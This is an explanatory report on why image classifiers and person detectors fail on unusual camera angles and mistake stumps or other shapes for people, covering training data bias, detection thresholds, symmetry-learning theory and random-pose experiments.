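# How image classifiers fail on unusual viewpoints and on natural shapes that resemble people

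## What image classifiers learn from photographs, and the two errors examined here

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one or more labels from a list, each with a score. A detector draws a box around each object it reports in an image and gives each box a label and a score. Phones use these programs to sort photos, cars use them to detect pedestrians, and rescue teams use them to search drone photos of hillsides for missing people.

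Developers train an image classifier on a large number of labelled photographs, rather than writing down what a person or a bus looks like. They adjust it until its labels mostly agree with the ones people gave, so what it learns depends on which photographs people happened to take. This report examines two errors. A classifier can miss or misname a familiar object because the camera was at an unusual angle, and it can report a person where there is only a rock, a tree stump or a pattern in wood.

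### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. A single number carries little information about whether the picture contains a dog, so the classifier, now almost always a neural network, transforms the numbers in layers. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. Each grid produces a high value wherever the pixels under it match its pattern, typically an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine these values to detect textures and then parts such as wheels or eyes. The other common design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. Both designs end with a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called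 features.

The network scores each label on its list by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the products, with a separate set of weights for each label. Suppose "dog" scores 4, "cat" 2 and "car" 1. A function called softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the program outputs "dog". These values always add up to 1, so some label gets the highest value even when the image shows nothing on the list. The textbook chapter *Object Recognition* explains that developers drop this constraint for images that may contain several things and compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each label.

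Training sets the weights. The network processes a labelled photograph, and a formula calculates a penalty, which is higher when the network gave the correct label a lower probability. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs. The standard collection for classifiers, ImageNet, has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

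Any pattern that tends to appear with the label will lower the penalty, so this procedure doesn't require the network to learn features of the whole object. *Object Recognition* gives the head of a dog, the wheels of a car, and the surrounding grass and sky as examples of such shortcuts. A network that relies on wheels will do well on photographs taken from the pavement, but the wheels are hidden when the camera is above the roof.

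### Boxes, thresholds and short texts

*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes person detection as determining whether anyone is in the scene and, if so, where. For each candidate object, the detector computes a label, a score and four numbers that define a box (two for position, one each for width and height). It produces far more candidates than there are objects, so the program removes near-duplicates and then discards every candidate whose score is below the confidence threshold, which the developer or the user sets. If the threshold is 0.5, the program does not display a candidate person with a score of 0.49.

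Vision-language models are trained on images and text together. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a list of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (a figure repeated in *CLIPure*, 2025). The training taught the networks to produce similar lists for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs.

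To label a picture with CLIP, the user writes a short text for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog". The user can change the labels without retraining the model. CLIP represents the image and each text as lists of numbers, which can be treated as arrows in space, and picks the label whose arrow forms the smallest angle with the image's arrow. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives the formula for this comparison, called cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the results, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. Other vision-language models answer questions about an image in sentences.

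### The parts of a viewpoint

Four quantities describe the view from a camera pointed at an object. Azimuth is the camera's direction around the object, which determines whether the front, a side or the back is visible. Elevation is the camera's angle above or below the level of the object, so the view is level at 0 degrees and from directly overhead at 90 degrees. Roll is the camera's rotation about its line of sight, which tilts the horizon and, at 180 degrees, turns the picture upside down. Distance determines how large the object appears. In *ImageNet3D*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had annotators record all four for more than 86,000 objects in ImageNet photographs.

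A camera pointing straight down gives a nadir view, and one pointing down at a slant gives an oblique view. An object's pose is its rotation and position relative to the camera. A bus lying on its roof in front of a level camera has the same outline as an upright bus in front of an upside-down camera, though the shadows and background differ.

### The habits of photographers

Most people take pictures from where they stand, hold the camera level and put the subject in the middle. *Snap Angle Prediction for 360° Panoramas* (2018) calls the habit of keeping the top of the camera towards the sky "human recording bias". Rough figures for tilt and roll come from *Detecting Vanishing Points using Global Image Context in a Non-Manhattan World* (2016), which produced artificial snapshots from street panoramas with settings meant to match casual photographers' pictures. Up-and-down tilt had a standard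 deviation of 10 degrees around level and never exceeded 30 degrees, while roll had a standard deviation of 5 degrees. With those settings, about 95 per cent of snapshots tilt by less than 20 degrees, and none look straight down (a nadir view).

In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, a paper on estimating depth from single photographs, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated the roll of 20,000 photographs sampled from SA-1B, a large public image collection. Most were close to level. The count is crude because the best of their roll estimators erred by 25.9 degrees on average on test images, and because they had trained the estimators on the assumption that most photographs are level. There is little doubt about that overall finding, but the exact distribution of roll is less certain.

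The ImageNet3D photographs have human annotations for elevation and azimuth. In *Ultimate3D*, He, Song and colleagues (2026) found these photographs "strongly biased toward frontal, eye-level views" and had to draw a balanced sample to make their test fair. They asked seven recent vision-language models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, which way the object faced and whether the camera was above, level with or below it. The models scored between 12 and 21 per cent on direction, where guessing gives 12.5, and between 32 and 43 per cent on elevation, where guessing gives 33.3. They answered "front" to most questions about direction, which shows how far the most common view dominates the answers. The test only covers naming the view, however, and a model that gets the camera angle wrong may well still name a chair correctly.

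"Eye level" is less accurate for small objects, because people look down at things like a mug on a table. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a dataset of everyday objects, has slightly more views from the front and from a little above, but its viewpoints are otherwise varied. Steep views of large objects remain rare. Nguyen and colleagues list overhead and slanting views of people as uncommon in ordinary detection data.

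Centring is easier to measure, because many datasets come with boxes around the objects. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that labelled objects in ImageNet cluster around the middle of the picture, rarely lie in a corner, and fill about half the image on average. They attribute this to photographers' aesthetic preferences. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) describes the same bias in MS-COCO, a standard training set for detectors.

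To measure how the habit affects accuracy, Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with plausible background and pasted the objects back in at smaller sizes. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled 76 per cent of the untouched pictures correctly. When the object was shrunk to a sixteenth of the image, accuracy fell to 39 per cent with the object in the centre and 33 per cent with it in the top right corner. When the background also came from a different picture, the figures were 9 and 7 per cent. Size and surroundings therefore affected accuracy much more than position did. The pasted objects kept their rectangular edges, which may account for part of the drop.

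Position mattered more in a test of CLIP and related models. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 17 models photographs of a small object on, beside or under a piece of furniture and had them choose among four descriptions of the picture. Every model's accuracy was 17.5 to 56 percentage points lower when the object was off-centre. Because an object under a table is often partly hidden, they also pasted objects of fixed size at different places on plain textures, and the gap persisted. In the models they examined more closely, the parts of the network that process the edges of the image registered the object, but that information was lost when the network combined the outputs of all the parts into one list of numbers.

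Collecting more pictures from the web may not supply the missing views, because web pictures come from the same photographers and developers tend to gather whatever is easiest to find. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) calls this second problem availability bias. *OOWL500* (2021) instead proposes flying drones around objects to photograph them from controlled angles.

A training set can also have gaps in its counterexamples. Computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros called this negative set bias, according to the survey *Salient Object Detection* (2014). If a detector's training pictures contain thousands of people but hardly any man-shaped stumps, it gets little training in telling the two apart.

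### A hiker missed and a stump reported

A drone directly above a hiker on a gravel path might photograph a round hat, the ends of two shoulders, the tips of two boots and a long shadow. A detector trained on street-level photographs might give the hiker a score of 0.12 for "person" and, with its threshold at 0.5, report nothing. A classifier with the same training might label the picture "umbrella". Both errors come from the camera angle. The detector's is a false negative, meaning it fails to report someone who is there, and the classifier's is a misnaming.

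A detector might be given a photograph of a burnt slope at dusk, taken at eye level, in which a charred trunk stands upright with a knob at the top and two broken branches at about shoulder height. If the detector draws a box around the trunk and labels it "person" with a score of 0.71, it has produced a false positive, which is a report of an object that is not there. People have a similar experience, called pareidolia, when they see a face or figure in something that contains none, such as a cloud or an electrical outlet. The word applies to a detector only by analogy, and experiments are needed to test whether the resemblance in shape causes the false positive.

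The hiker seen from overhead is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that was absent or rare in the training data. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for objects in strange poses, such as a school bus that a classifier recognises from the front but not when it is overturned. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training set, so the hiker would be ordinary for a detector trained on drone pictures. Neither the hiker nor the trunk is an adversarial example, which is an input that somebody has chosen or altered to make a model err.

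### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector processes a set of pictures containing 8 people. It makes 10 reports, and 6 of them are right. The other 4 are false positives, and the 2 people it missed are false negatives. Precision, the share of reports that are right, is 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Recall, the share of real people that the detector reports, is 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

Both figures depend on the threshold. With invented numbers for a stricter and a looser setting, the same detector might give this:

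| Threshold | Reports | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Lowering the threshold reduces missed people but increases false positives. Here, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 finds one more person and adds 14 false positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. A rescue team may gladly check 14 stumps to find one hiker, but the same number of false positives may be unacceptable in a filter that sends every report to the police.

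Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in a single number. If the 10 reports are ranked by score and the first four, the sixth and the eighth are right, the precision up to each right report is 1, 1, 1, 1, 5/6 and 6/8. The two people never found count as zero, so the average over all 8 people is 0.70, which is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A report counts as right only if its box overlaps the true one enough, and benchmarks commonly average over several overlap thresholds as well as over object classes. The course notes *Overview* give the range of thresholds for MS-COCO as 0.5 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect overlap.

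No threshold corrects both errors in the two invented pictures, because the trunk scores higher than the hiker. At 0.8 the detector no longer reports the trunk but still misses the hiker, and at 0.1 it reports both. Correcting both errors would require different scores, from other training data or another model.

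## Theory: what a camera angle hides and what a network can learn about angles

A change of camera angle can cause an error in two ways. It can remove information from the picture, or it can present the information in a form that is rare in the training data. Both usually happen when a drone photographs a hiker from overhead. Better training can help with rare forms but not with missing information.

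### A standing person at three camera angles

Treat a standing person as a box 1.75 metres tall, 0.5 metres wide and 0.3 metres deep from chest to back. A distant camera in front of the person points down by some angle below the horizontal, called the depression angle. The steeper the angle, the shorter the front of the box looks, by a factor of cos(angle). At the same time the top of the box comes into view and adds depth × sin(angle). The person's apparent height is therefore:

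height × cos(angle) + depth × sin(angle)

Converting this to pixels requires the ground sampling distance, which *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) defines as the actual distance that one pixel represents. At 4 centimetres per pixel, the results are:

| Depression angle | Calculation | Apparent height | Height × width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
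| 0° (level) | 1.75 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 | 1.75 m | 44 × 12.5 |
| 60° (oblique) | 1.75 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.866 | 1.13 m | 28 × 12.5 |
| 90° (nadir) | 1.75 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 m | 7.5 × 12.5 |

As the camera moves from level to overhead, the person shrinks from about 550 pixels to about 94. The top of the head and shoulders makes up almost a quarter of the apparent height at 60 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees. Real people have rounder outlines than boxes, so the true pixel counts are somewhat lower.

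Four centimetres per pixel is a coarse resolution, for which *Segmentation of arbitrary features in very high resolution remote sensing imagery* (2024) lists a flight height of about 150 metres with one common drone. That height is above the legal limit in most countries. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) gives a height of 40 to 65 metres for search flights. At 50 metres, the same camera would record three times as many pixels in each direction, or about 23 by 38 pixels for the person seen from overhead. Flying lower shows the hat and shoulders in more detail, but the face and legs stay out of view.

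The table's figures also apply only if the camera stays at the same distance from the person. If the drone keeps its height and views the person at 60 degrees instead of from directly overhead, the line of sight becomes 15 per cent longer and the 28 pixels drop to about 25. The surrounding ground loses more detail, with each pixel covering 5.3 centimetres instead of 4, according to the formula for slanted cameras in *Ground Sample Distance Constrained k-Coverage Viewpoint Planning via Set Multi-Cover Formulation* (2026).

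Search teams nevertheless have good reasons to point the camera straight down. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue* gives two: vegetation blocks less of the view, and pictures are easier to place on a map.

How much of a person's outline a camera sees depends on the angle between the line of sight and the long axis of the body. A person lying on their back shows a full outline from above, 44 by 12.5 pixels, just as a standing person does to a level camera. In this respect, an injured hiker lying on the ground is easier to detect from overhead than one who is standing.

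### Accidental viewpoints

Some views hide far more than the overhead view of a hiker. A painting 1 metre wide and 2 centimetres thick, photographed exactly edge-on, appears as a strip 2 centimetres wide with none of the picture visible. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a painting as its example of an accidental viewpoint, a camera position that happens to hide an object's three-dimensional structure. Moving the camera 5 degrees around the painting widens the strip to about 11 centimetres and brings some of the canvas into view. Vision researchers often assume that such coincidences don't occur. *Learning to Reconstruct Shapes from Unseen Classes* (2018) defines this "generic viewpoint assumption" as assuming that the observer is not in a special position relative to the object.

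No model can recover what an accidental view leaves out, because a program that has only the picture must give the same answer for any two objects that produce identical pictures. A ball, a cylinder seen end-on and a cone seen from below all have a disc as their outline. Suppose that shading doesn't help to distinguish them, and that 70 per cent of such discs are balls, 20 per cent cylinders and 10 per cent cones. The best possible program answers "ball" every time and is right 70 per cent of the time. It can do better only with other evidence, such as the surroundings or a second photograph. People face the same limit. *HoW-3D* (2022), a paper on reconstructing objects from single images, notes that even humans can't infer the structure behind a large plane without prior knowledge of the scene, and its dataset relied on volunteers to check for such views.

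Michalkiewicz and colleagues looked for accidental viewpoints in the features of nine large vision models. They called a view unstable if a small camera movement changed the features a lot, then used clustering to separate accidental views from views that were merely rare in training. The models overlapped moderately on which views were accidental, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, but only 0.12 on which were rare. This would be expected if accidental views depend on the object and the camera, while rarity depends on each model's training data. The sorting was approximate, matching a human annotator's labels for accidental views 78 per cent of the time on average.

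The hiker seen from overhead is hard to recognize mostly because the view is rare. The picture still shows shoulders, boots and a long shadow, and a person who has looked at many drone photographs can learn to interpret them. A painting seen edge-on offers much less to learn from, and CLIP almost never labels edge-on views of catalogue objects correctly.

### What a network learns from rotations of other objects

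Developers can't photograph every object from every side, so it would help if a network could learn about rotation from some objects and apply it to others. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child's experience of turning toys over by hand but seeing heavy furniture from only a few sides. They ask whether a network trained on some classes at all rotations, and on other classes at only some rotations, will recognise the missing views.

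Their experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each digit rotated in steps of 45 degrees to give eight versions. They removed the upright version of one digit, for instance every upright 5, and trained three kinds of network on the rest: a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. All three did about as well on ordinary test images as on the training images. Their accuracy was considerably lower on the missing upright digits, and more than 1,000 passes through the training data didn't improve it. Accuracy did improve when the rotation steps were smaller, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

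To explain this, Perin and Deny replaced the network with a kernel machine. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two images are. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new image from the labels of the training images and its similarity to each one. In the limit where a network's layers are infinitely wide, training the network is equivalent to using a kernel machine whose kernel depends only on the network's design. Whether the machine labels the missing image correctly then depends on which training images are similar to it.

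Take two digits, 4 and 7, each upright and upside down, and give the 4s the label +1 and the 7s the label −1. Arrange the four images in a ring so that the digits alternate, and assume that similarity depends only on how many steps apart two images are. A Fourier transform of the similarities then gives one number, λ, for each frequency of variation around the ring. The highest frequency alternates between plus and minus, exactly like the labels. If one image is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is:

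error = (1/λ for the highest frequency) ÷ (average of 1/λ over all frequencies)

The prediction has the correct sign when the error is below 1. Suppose the upright 4 is missing, each image has similarity 1 to itself, and the upright 4 has similarity 0.5 to each 7 but only 0.2 to the upside-down 4. The four values of λ are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, with the highest frequency last. The error is 5 ÷ 1.99, or 2.51, so the machine predicts −1.51 and misclassifies the 4 as a 7. If the similarities are instead 0.1 to each 7 and 0.4 to the upside-down 4, the error falls to 0.70 and the prediction is +0.30, which is correct.

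In both cases the training data include a 7 that keeps its label when turned upside down, but the kernel machine has no step for applying this to the 4, because it classifies images only by their similarity to training images. Pixel by pixel, a rotated digit may be very different from the original, and Perin and Deny note that an upside-down 4 might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The machine therefore generalizes only where local structure (an image's closest neighbours have the right label) outweighs the structure that the rotation creates between distant images. This happens when the classes are far apart or the rotations are closely spaced.

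Real digits don't form such a regular ring. Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make them regular, a step they say they couldn't justify in advance. The formula still tracked the errors of exact kernel calculations for several network designs. It also roughly matched the accuracy of an ordinary trained network. That accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles, without the sudden jump one might expect if the network had discovered the rotation rule.

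A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions was an exception in two cases. It handled shifted digits perfectly, because that design ignores position. It also made surprisingly few errors on rotated digits, where the formula fitted it less well. Perin and Deny suggest that it picks up small local patterns that recur across rotations, but they can't fully explain the result. They conclude more generally that conventional networks lack a mechanism for learning symmetries that their designers haven't built in.

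### Transfer between similar objects

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful result with a similar design in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They trained networks to tell apart 50 individual airplanes in rendered pictures. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of the airplanes in every orientation, and the rest in only a narrow range. The researchers then tested whether the networks could identify the rest in orientations they had not seen them in, where random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time. They repeated the experiment with cars and with abstract figures made of blocks.

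Accuracy on the missing orientations rose as more airplanes appeared in full. The total number of pictures stayed at 200,000, so the gain came from variety, not more data. The network generalized to orientations a small turn away from familiar ones and, above all, to in-plane rotations, where the picture turns like a sheet of paper on a table. It also generalized to some views with a matching outline, such as the back of an airplane it had trained on from the front. On all other orientations, accuracy was at or below chance. A formula based on these three kinds of similarity correlated with the measured pattern at above 0.8 in every condition.

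Cooper and colleagues explain the transfer by shared features. A unit in the network might respond to a wing tip, and training on the fully shown airplanes would make it respond to wing tips at many angles. The other airplanes also have wing tips, so the network would get better at recognizing them without extra pictures. As evidence, they found that units that responded stably to the fully shown objects across orientations tended to do the same for the others. This is a correlation, and a stronger test would disable those units and check whether the transfer disappears.

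The two papers disagree about in-plane rotation. Perin and Deny's networks mostly failed to transfer it, while Cooper and colleagues' networks partly succeeded. The training data may explain much of the difference. Perin and Deny's eight versions of a digit were 45 degrees apart, while Cooper and colleagues had thousands of pictures of each airplane, and Perin and Deny found that closer spacing helps. Airplanes also have more parts in common than a 4 and a 7. Network design may also matter, because ResNet-18, the main network in the airplane experiments, averages its features over positions, as does the network that did unexpectedly well on rotated digits. But design can't be the whole explanation, since a vision transformer showed the same pattern on airplanes.

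They agree that a network does well on views close to those it trained on, and that training on a wider range of views helps. Neither gives a reason to expect it to do well when the camera moves to a distant side of the object. Cooper and colleagues observed networks failing in that case and suspect the cause is that parts of the object hide one another. Perin and Deny tested only flat images, but expect three-dimensional rotation to be even harder.

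Going from a level view of a standing hiker to an overhead one is a 90-degree rotation out of the picture plane, and learning transfers badly across rotations of this kind. An overhead picture of someone lying on their back shows the same side of the body as a level picture of someone standing, so the two differ roughly by a rotation within the picture plane, as an upside-down photograph does from an upright one. On this reasoning, in overhead pictures, a detector trained at street level should find people lying down more easily than people standing, even apart from their larger size in pixels.

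### Why a resemblance produces a label

So far the theory explains why a network might fail to recognise a hiker, but not why it would call a stump a person. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains part of the answer: traditional classifiers must put every test image into one of the trained classes. They return the label with the highest score.

Suppose a classifier has only the labels "person", "dog" and "car". For a charred stump with a knob on top, it computes scores of 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The middle column below shows the softmax probabilities, and the last column shows the probabilities after adding the label "stump" with a score of 4.

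| Label | Score | Three labels | With "stump" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| dog | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| car | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| stump | 4 | not on the list | 0.79 |

The picture and the score for "person" are the same in both columns, but the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.18 once a better label is available. A high probability therefore means only that "person" scored well compared with the other labels. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 5 from all three original scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though the evidence for every label is now weak. This helps explain the warning in *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) that softmax probabilities are unreliable for identifying unknown classes. One remedy is OpenMax, which adds a calculated score for "unknown" and rejects the image if that score is the highest or if the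 top probability is too low. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) tested OpenMax on microscopic organisms, where new species keep turning up.

Forced choice explains less about detectors, many of which compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each label. With the usual formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), a score of 2.5 for "person" gives a probability of 0.92, and subtracting 5 from the score lowers the probability to 0.08. Such a detector can report no object at all. If it reports a stump as a person, the stump's features must have produced a high "person" score regardless of the scores for other labels, perhaps because the training data had few stumps to push that score down. Vision-language models that answer in sentences can also, in principle, give an answer other than a label, though some answer "human" even for blank patches.

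Whether a network mistakes a stump for a person depends partly on whether it relies on shape or texture. The influential paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. A ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9 per cent, an indri (a kind of lemur) with 26.4 per cent and a black swan with 9.6 per cent, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. Across 1,280 such images, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9 per cent of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. When the same network was trained on photographs repainted in random styles, it chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, so the bias came largely from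 the training data.

A later test disputes that texture was the main cause. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "textures" in those images also contained pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. Instead of putting two cues in conflict, they removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

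| | Texture smoothed | Cut into 3 × 3 pieces and shuffled | Cut into 6 × 6 pieces and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when shuffling broke up small parts such as ears and handles, so it relied mainly on local shape. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. That is relevant to drones, although those networks classified land use, not people. The method is also imperfect, because smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling adds artificial edges.

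Both papers indicate that older networks depend heavily on local detail. A ResNet-50 with basic training keeps 83 per cent of its accuracy when the picture is cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so it might mistake a stump for a person because of a head-like knob or a patch of bark that resembles clothing, even without a convincing human outline. CLIP's profile is close to that of people, so its mistakes may come more often from shapes that also look human to us. This test can't show whether they do, because it used only pictures of real objects.

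The camera angle can also create a misleading resemblance. Michalkiewicz and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes a mattress seen from the front for a closed laptop. They attribute the error to the training data, which contain many more laptops than mattresses from that viewpoint.

### How far the theory reaches

Perin and Deny's theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks whose kernel stays fixed during training. In real networks the kernel changes, especially early in training, and Perin and Deny say they can't rule out that networks that learn new features could also learn symmetries. Two papers from 2026 give some reason to think they could. In one of them, *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied kernel machines that adjust their measure of similarity while learning modular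 addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The machines generalized by recovering the symmetry of the problem, but whether they did depended on the training examples. In one case, accuracy on the held-out sums rose from 0 to 98 per cent when the researchers removed a single training example.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to recognise objects from the three-dimensional coordinates of points on their surfaces. After training on a limited range of rotations, the networks also handled larger ones. The researchers traced this to the way a transformer compares points, which can rely on products of coordinates that rotation leaves unchanged. The result doesn't contradict Perin and Deny's finding about transfer from one class to another, because a photograph contains no such coordinates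 and the training data included rotated examples of every class. But it does show that "no mechanism" is too strong a claim about all networks and all inputs.

The theory can't predict an error rate for large models trained on web photographs. It implies that training on dense enough coverage of viewpoints is sufficient, but it doesn't specify how dense, and outsiders rarely know how many steep views such a training set contains. The models may also represent viewpoint in ways that a theory of rotated digits doesn't cover. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere, keeping their centres at the same pixels while the camera moved. A linear formula fitted to the features of eight large models estimated the viewing direction. When the camera moved outside the range used for fitting, the error stayed between 6 and 8 degrees for seven of the models.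 A small network that used only the measured sizes and shadows of the spheres was off by 63 degrees.

This is good evidence that the features contain more than a few visible measurements. But the models' training data may well have included similar viewpoints, as Ding notes, so it isn't evidence that the models coped with new ones. A model whose features contain information about the camera direction can also still mislabel an object seen from that direction.

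## Experiments that turn the object or move the camera

The theory gives no error rates, and ordinary photographs include too few unusual views to measure them. Several groups have therefore made their own test pictures, either by rendering 3D models or by having people pose and photograph objects at home. The earliest experiments tested networks from the 2010s, so their error rates no longer describe the best models. Their methods are still useful, and tests of newer networks have found that they also lose accuracy on unusual views, though less than the older ones did.

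### Thirty objects in random poses

For their 2018 paper, Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D computer models of objects and kept the 30 that looked most realistic. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and the other 10 included a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. Each matched an ImageNet category. The main classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network that labelled 77 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. It labelled 83 per cent of the rendered objects correctly when they stood upright in front of a level camera and were turned in 30-degree steps. Poor rendering therefore can't explain most of its later errors.

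The search for errors was simple. For each picture, a program drew six random numbers. Three were rotation angles: yaw, which turns a vehicle as if on a turntable, pitch, which raises or lowers its nose, and roll, which tips it onto its side. Two more set the object's position in the frame, and the last set its distance from the camera. The program rendered the object on a plain grey background and recorded Inception-v3's label. It did this a million times per object under each of three lighting levels. (A second procedure adjusted the pose step by step to produce a chosen wrong label, which makes it a form of attack.)

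For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in 3.09 per cent of the pictures, with results ranging from 0.29 per cent for a jeep to 49.88 per cent for the umbrella. Across the 30 objects, its wrong answers included 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The network was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a median probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 when it was right, so a confidence threshold would have removed many of the errors. But the median object still received 240 different wrong labels with a probability above 0.7.

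### What the 3 per cent includes

The random poses that gave 3.09 per cent accuracy included very distant vehicles as well as overturned ones that filled the picture, and the correct answers were concentrated near the camera. The program drew the distance evenly from a range 28 units deep. In a second renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues matched to the first as closely as they could, that range ran from 2 to 30 units from the camera. The ordinary views that gave 83 per cent accuracy were at 4, 6 and 8 units. If the main renderer used the same distances, 79 per cent of the random poses were farther away than any ordinary view. An object that just fills the width of the frame at 4 units takes up 13 per cent of the width at 30 units, and less than 2 per cent of the area.

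A rough calculation suggests that distance explains only part of the drop in accuracy. If Inception-v3 recognised nothing beyond 8 units, all its correct answers came from the nearest 6 units of the 28-unit range, or 21 per cent of the poses. Its accuracy on those poses would then be 3.09 ÷ 0.214, or about 14 per cent, which is still far below 83 per cent. If it also recognised some distant objects, its accuracy at close range was even lower. Some of the remaining drop comes from cropping, because the program ensured only that the object's centre was inside the frame, and half of a nearby bus could be outside it.

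Alcorn and colleagues also ran the random search on five balls. Inception-v3 mislabelled three soccer balls in 4 to 5 per cent of poses, a volleyball in 47 per cent and a ping-pong ball in 48 per cent. A soccer ball looks much the same from every side, so its low error rate suggests that distance and position cause few errors when rotation barely changes the image. The comparison with a jeep is imperfect, because a black-and-white ball may be easier to recognise at a small size.

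ImageNet's label list also lowers the score because it has separate labels for many similar vehicles. The four worst results were for the jeep, a moving van, a beach wagon and a minivan. Labelling a minivan "minibus" counts as an error, although that mistake would rarely matter to a driver. But such near misses can't explain the hundreds of different wrong labels per object.

### Small changes and shared errors

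To find out how fragile the correct answers were, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly labelled poses of each object. They changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values across its full range. The medians were:

| What changed | Share of new pictures mislabelled | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
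| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

The last column gives the nearest error found from a typical starting pose. It doesn't mean that a tilt of 8 degrees usually changes the label. About four of 100 random pitch values would fall within 8 degrees of the starting value, and at a typical pose the network got all of those right. The starting poses also came from the random search, so many may already have been barely recognisable. The table does confirm that distance matters, since changing it alone reduced accuracy about as much as changing pitch or roll.

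Alcorn and colleagues then tested whether other networks failed on the same pictures. For each object, they selected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet, an older network, mislabelled 99.9 per cent of them and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4 per cent. The AlexNet figure is weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67 per cent of random poses of these objects. ResNet-50 repeated Inception-v3's exact wrong label in 27.7 per cent of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1 per cent. These matches are better evidence, because chance would produce very few of them with 999 wrong labels available.

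The detector YOLOv3 provided a clearer comparison. It was trained on a different dataset, MS-COCO, which had labels for 13 of the objects. YOLOv3 was right on 81 per cent of random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but on only 24.5 per cent of those that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. For the school bus, the figures were 60 and 0.3 per cent. The results for "person" came from a model of a pair of jeans with no one wearing them. "Person" counted as the right answer, and YOLOv3 gave it in 70 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled.

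These failures may all occur because the training photographs lack similar views. For a selection of mislabelled poses, Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 photographs in the object's own ImageNet category for the closest matches, and found none that really resembled the poses.

Adding the missing poses to the training data helped mainly with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified pictures of each of 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. On seven new objects from the same categories, such as a different school bus, it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent.

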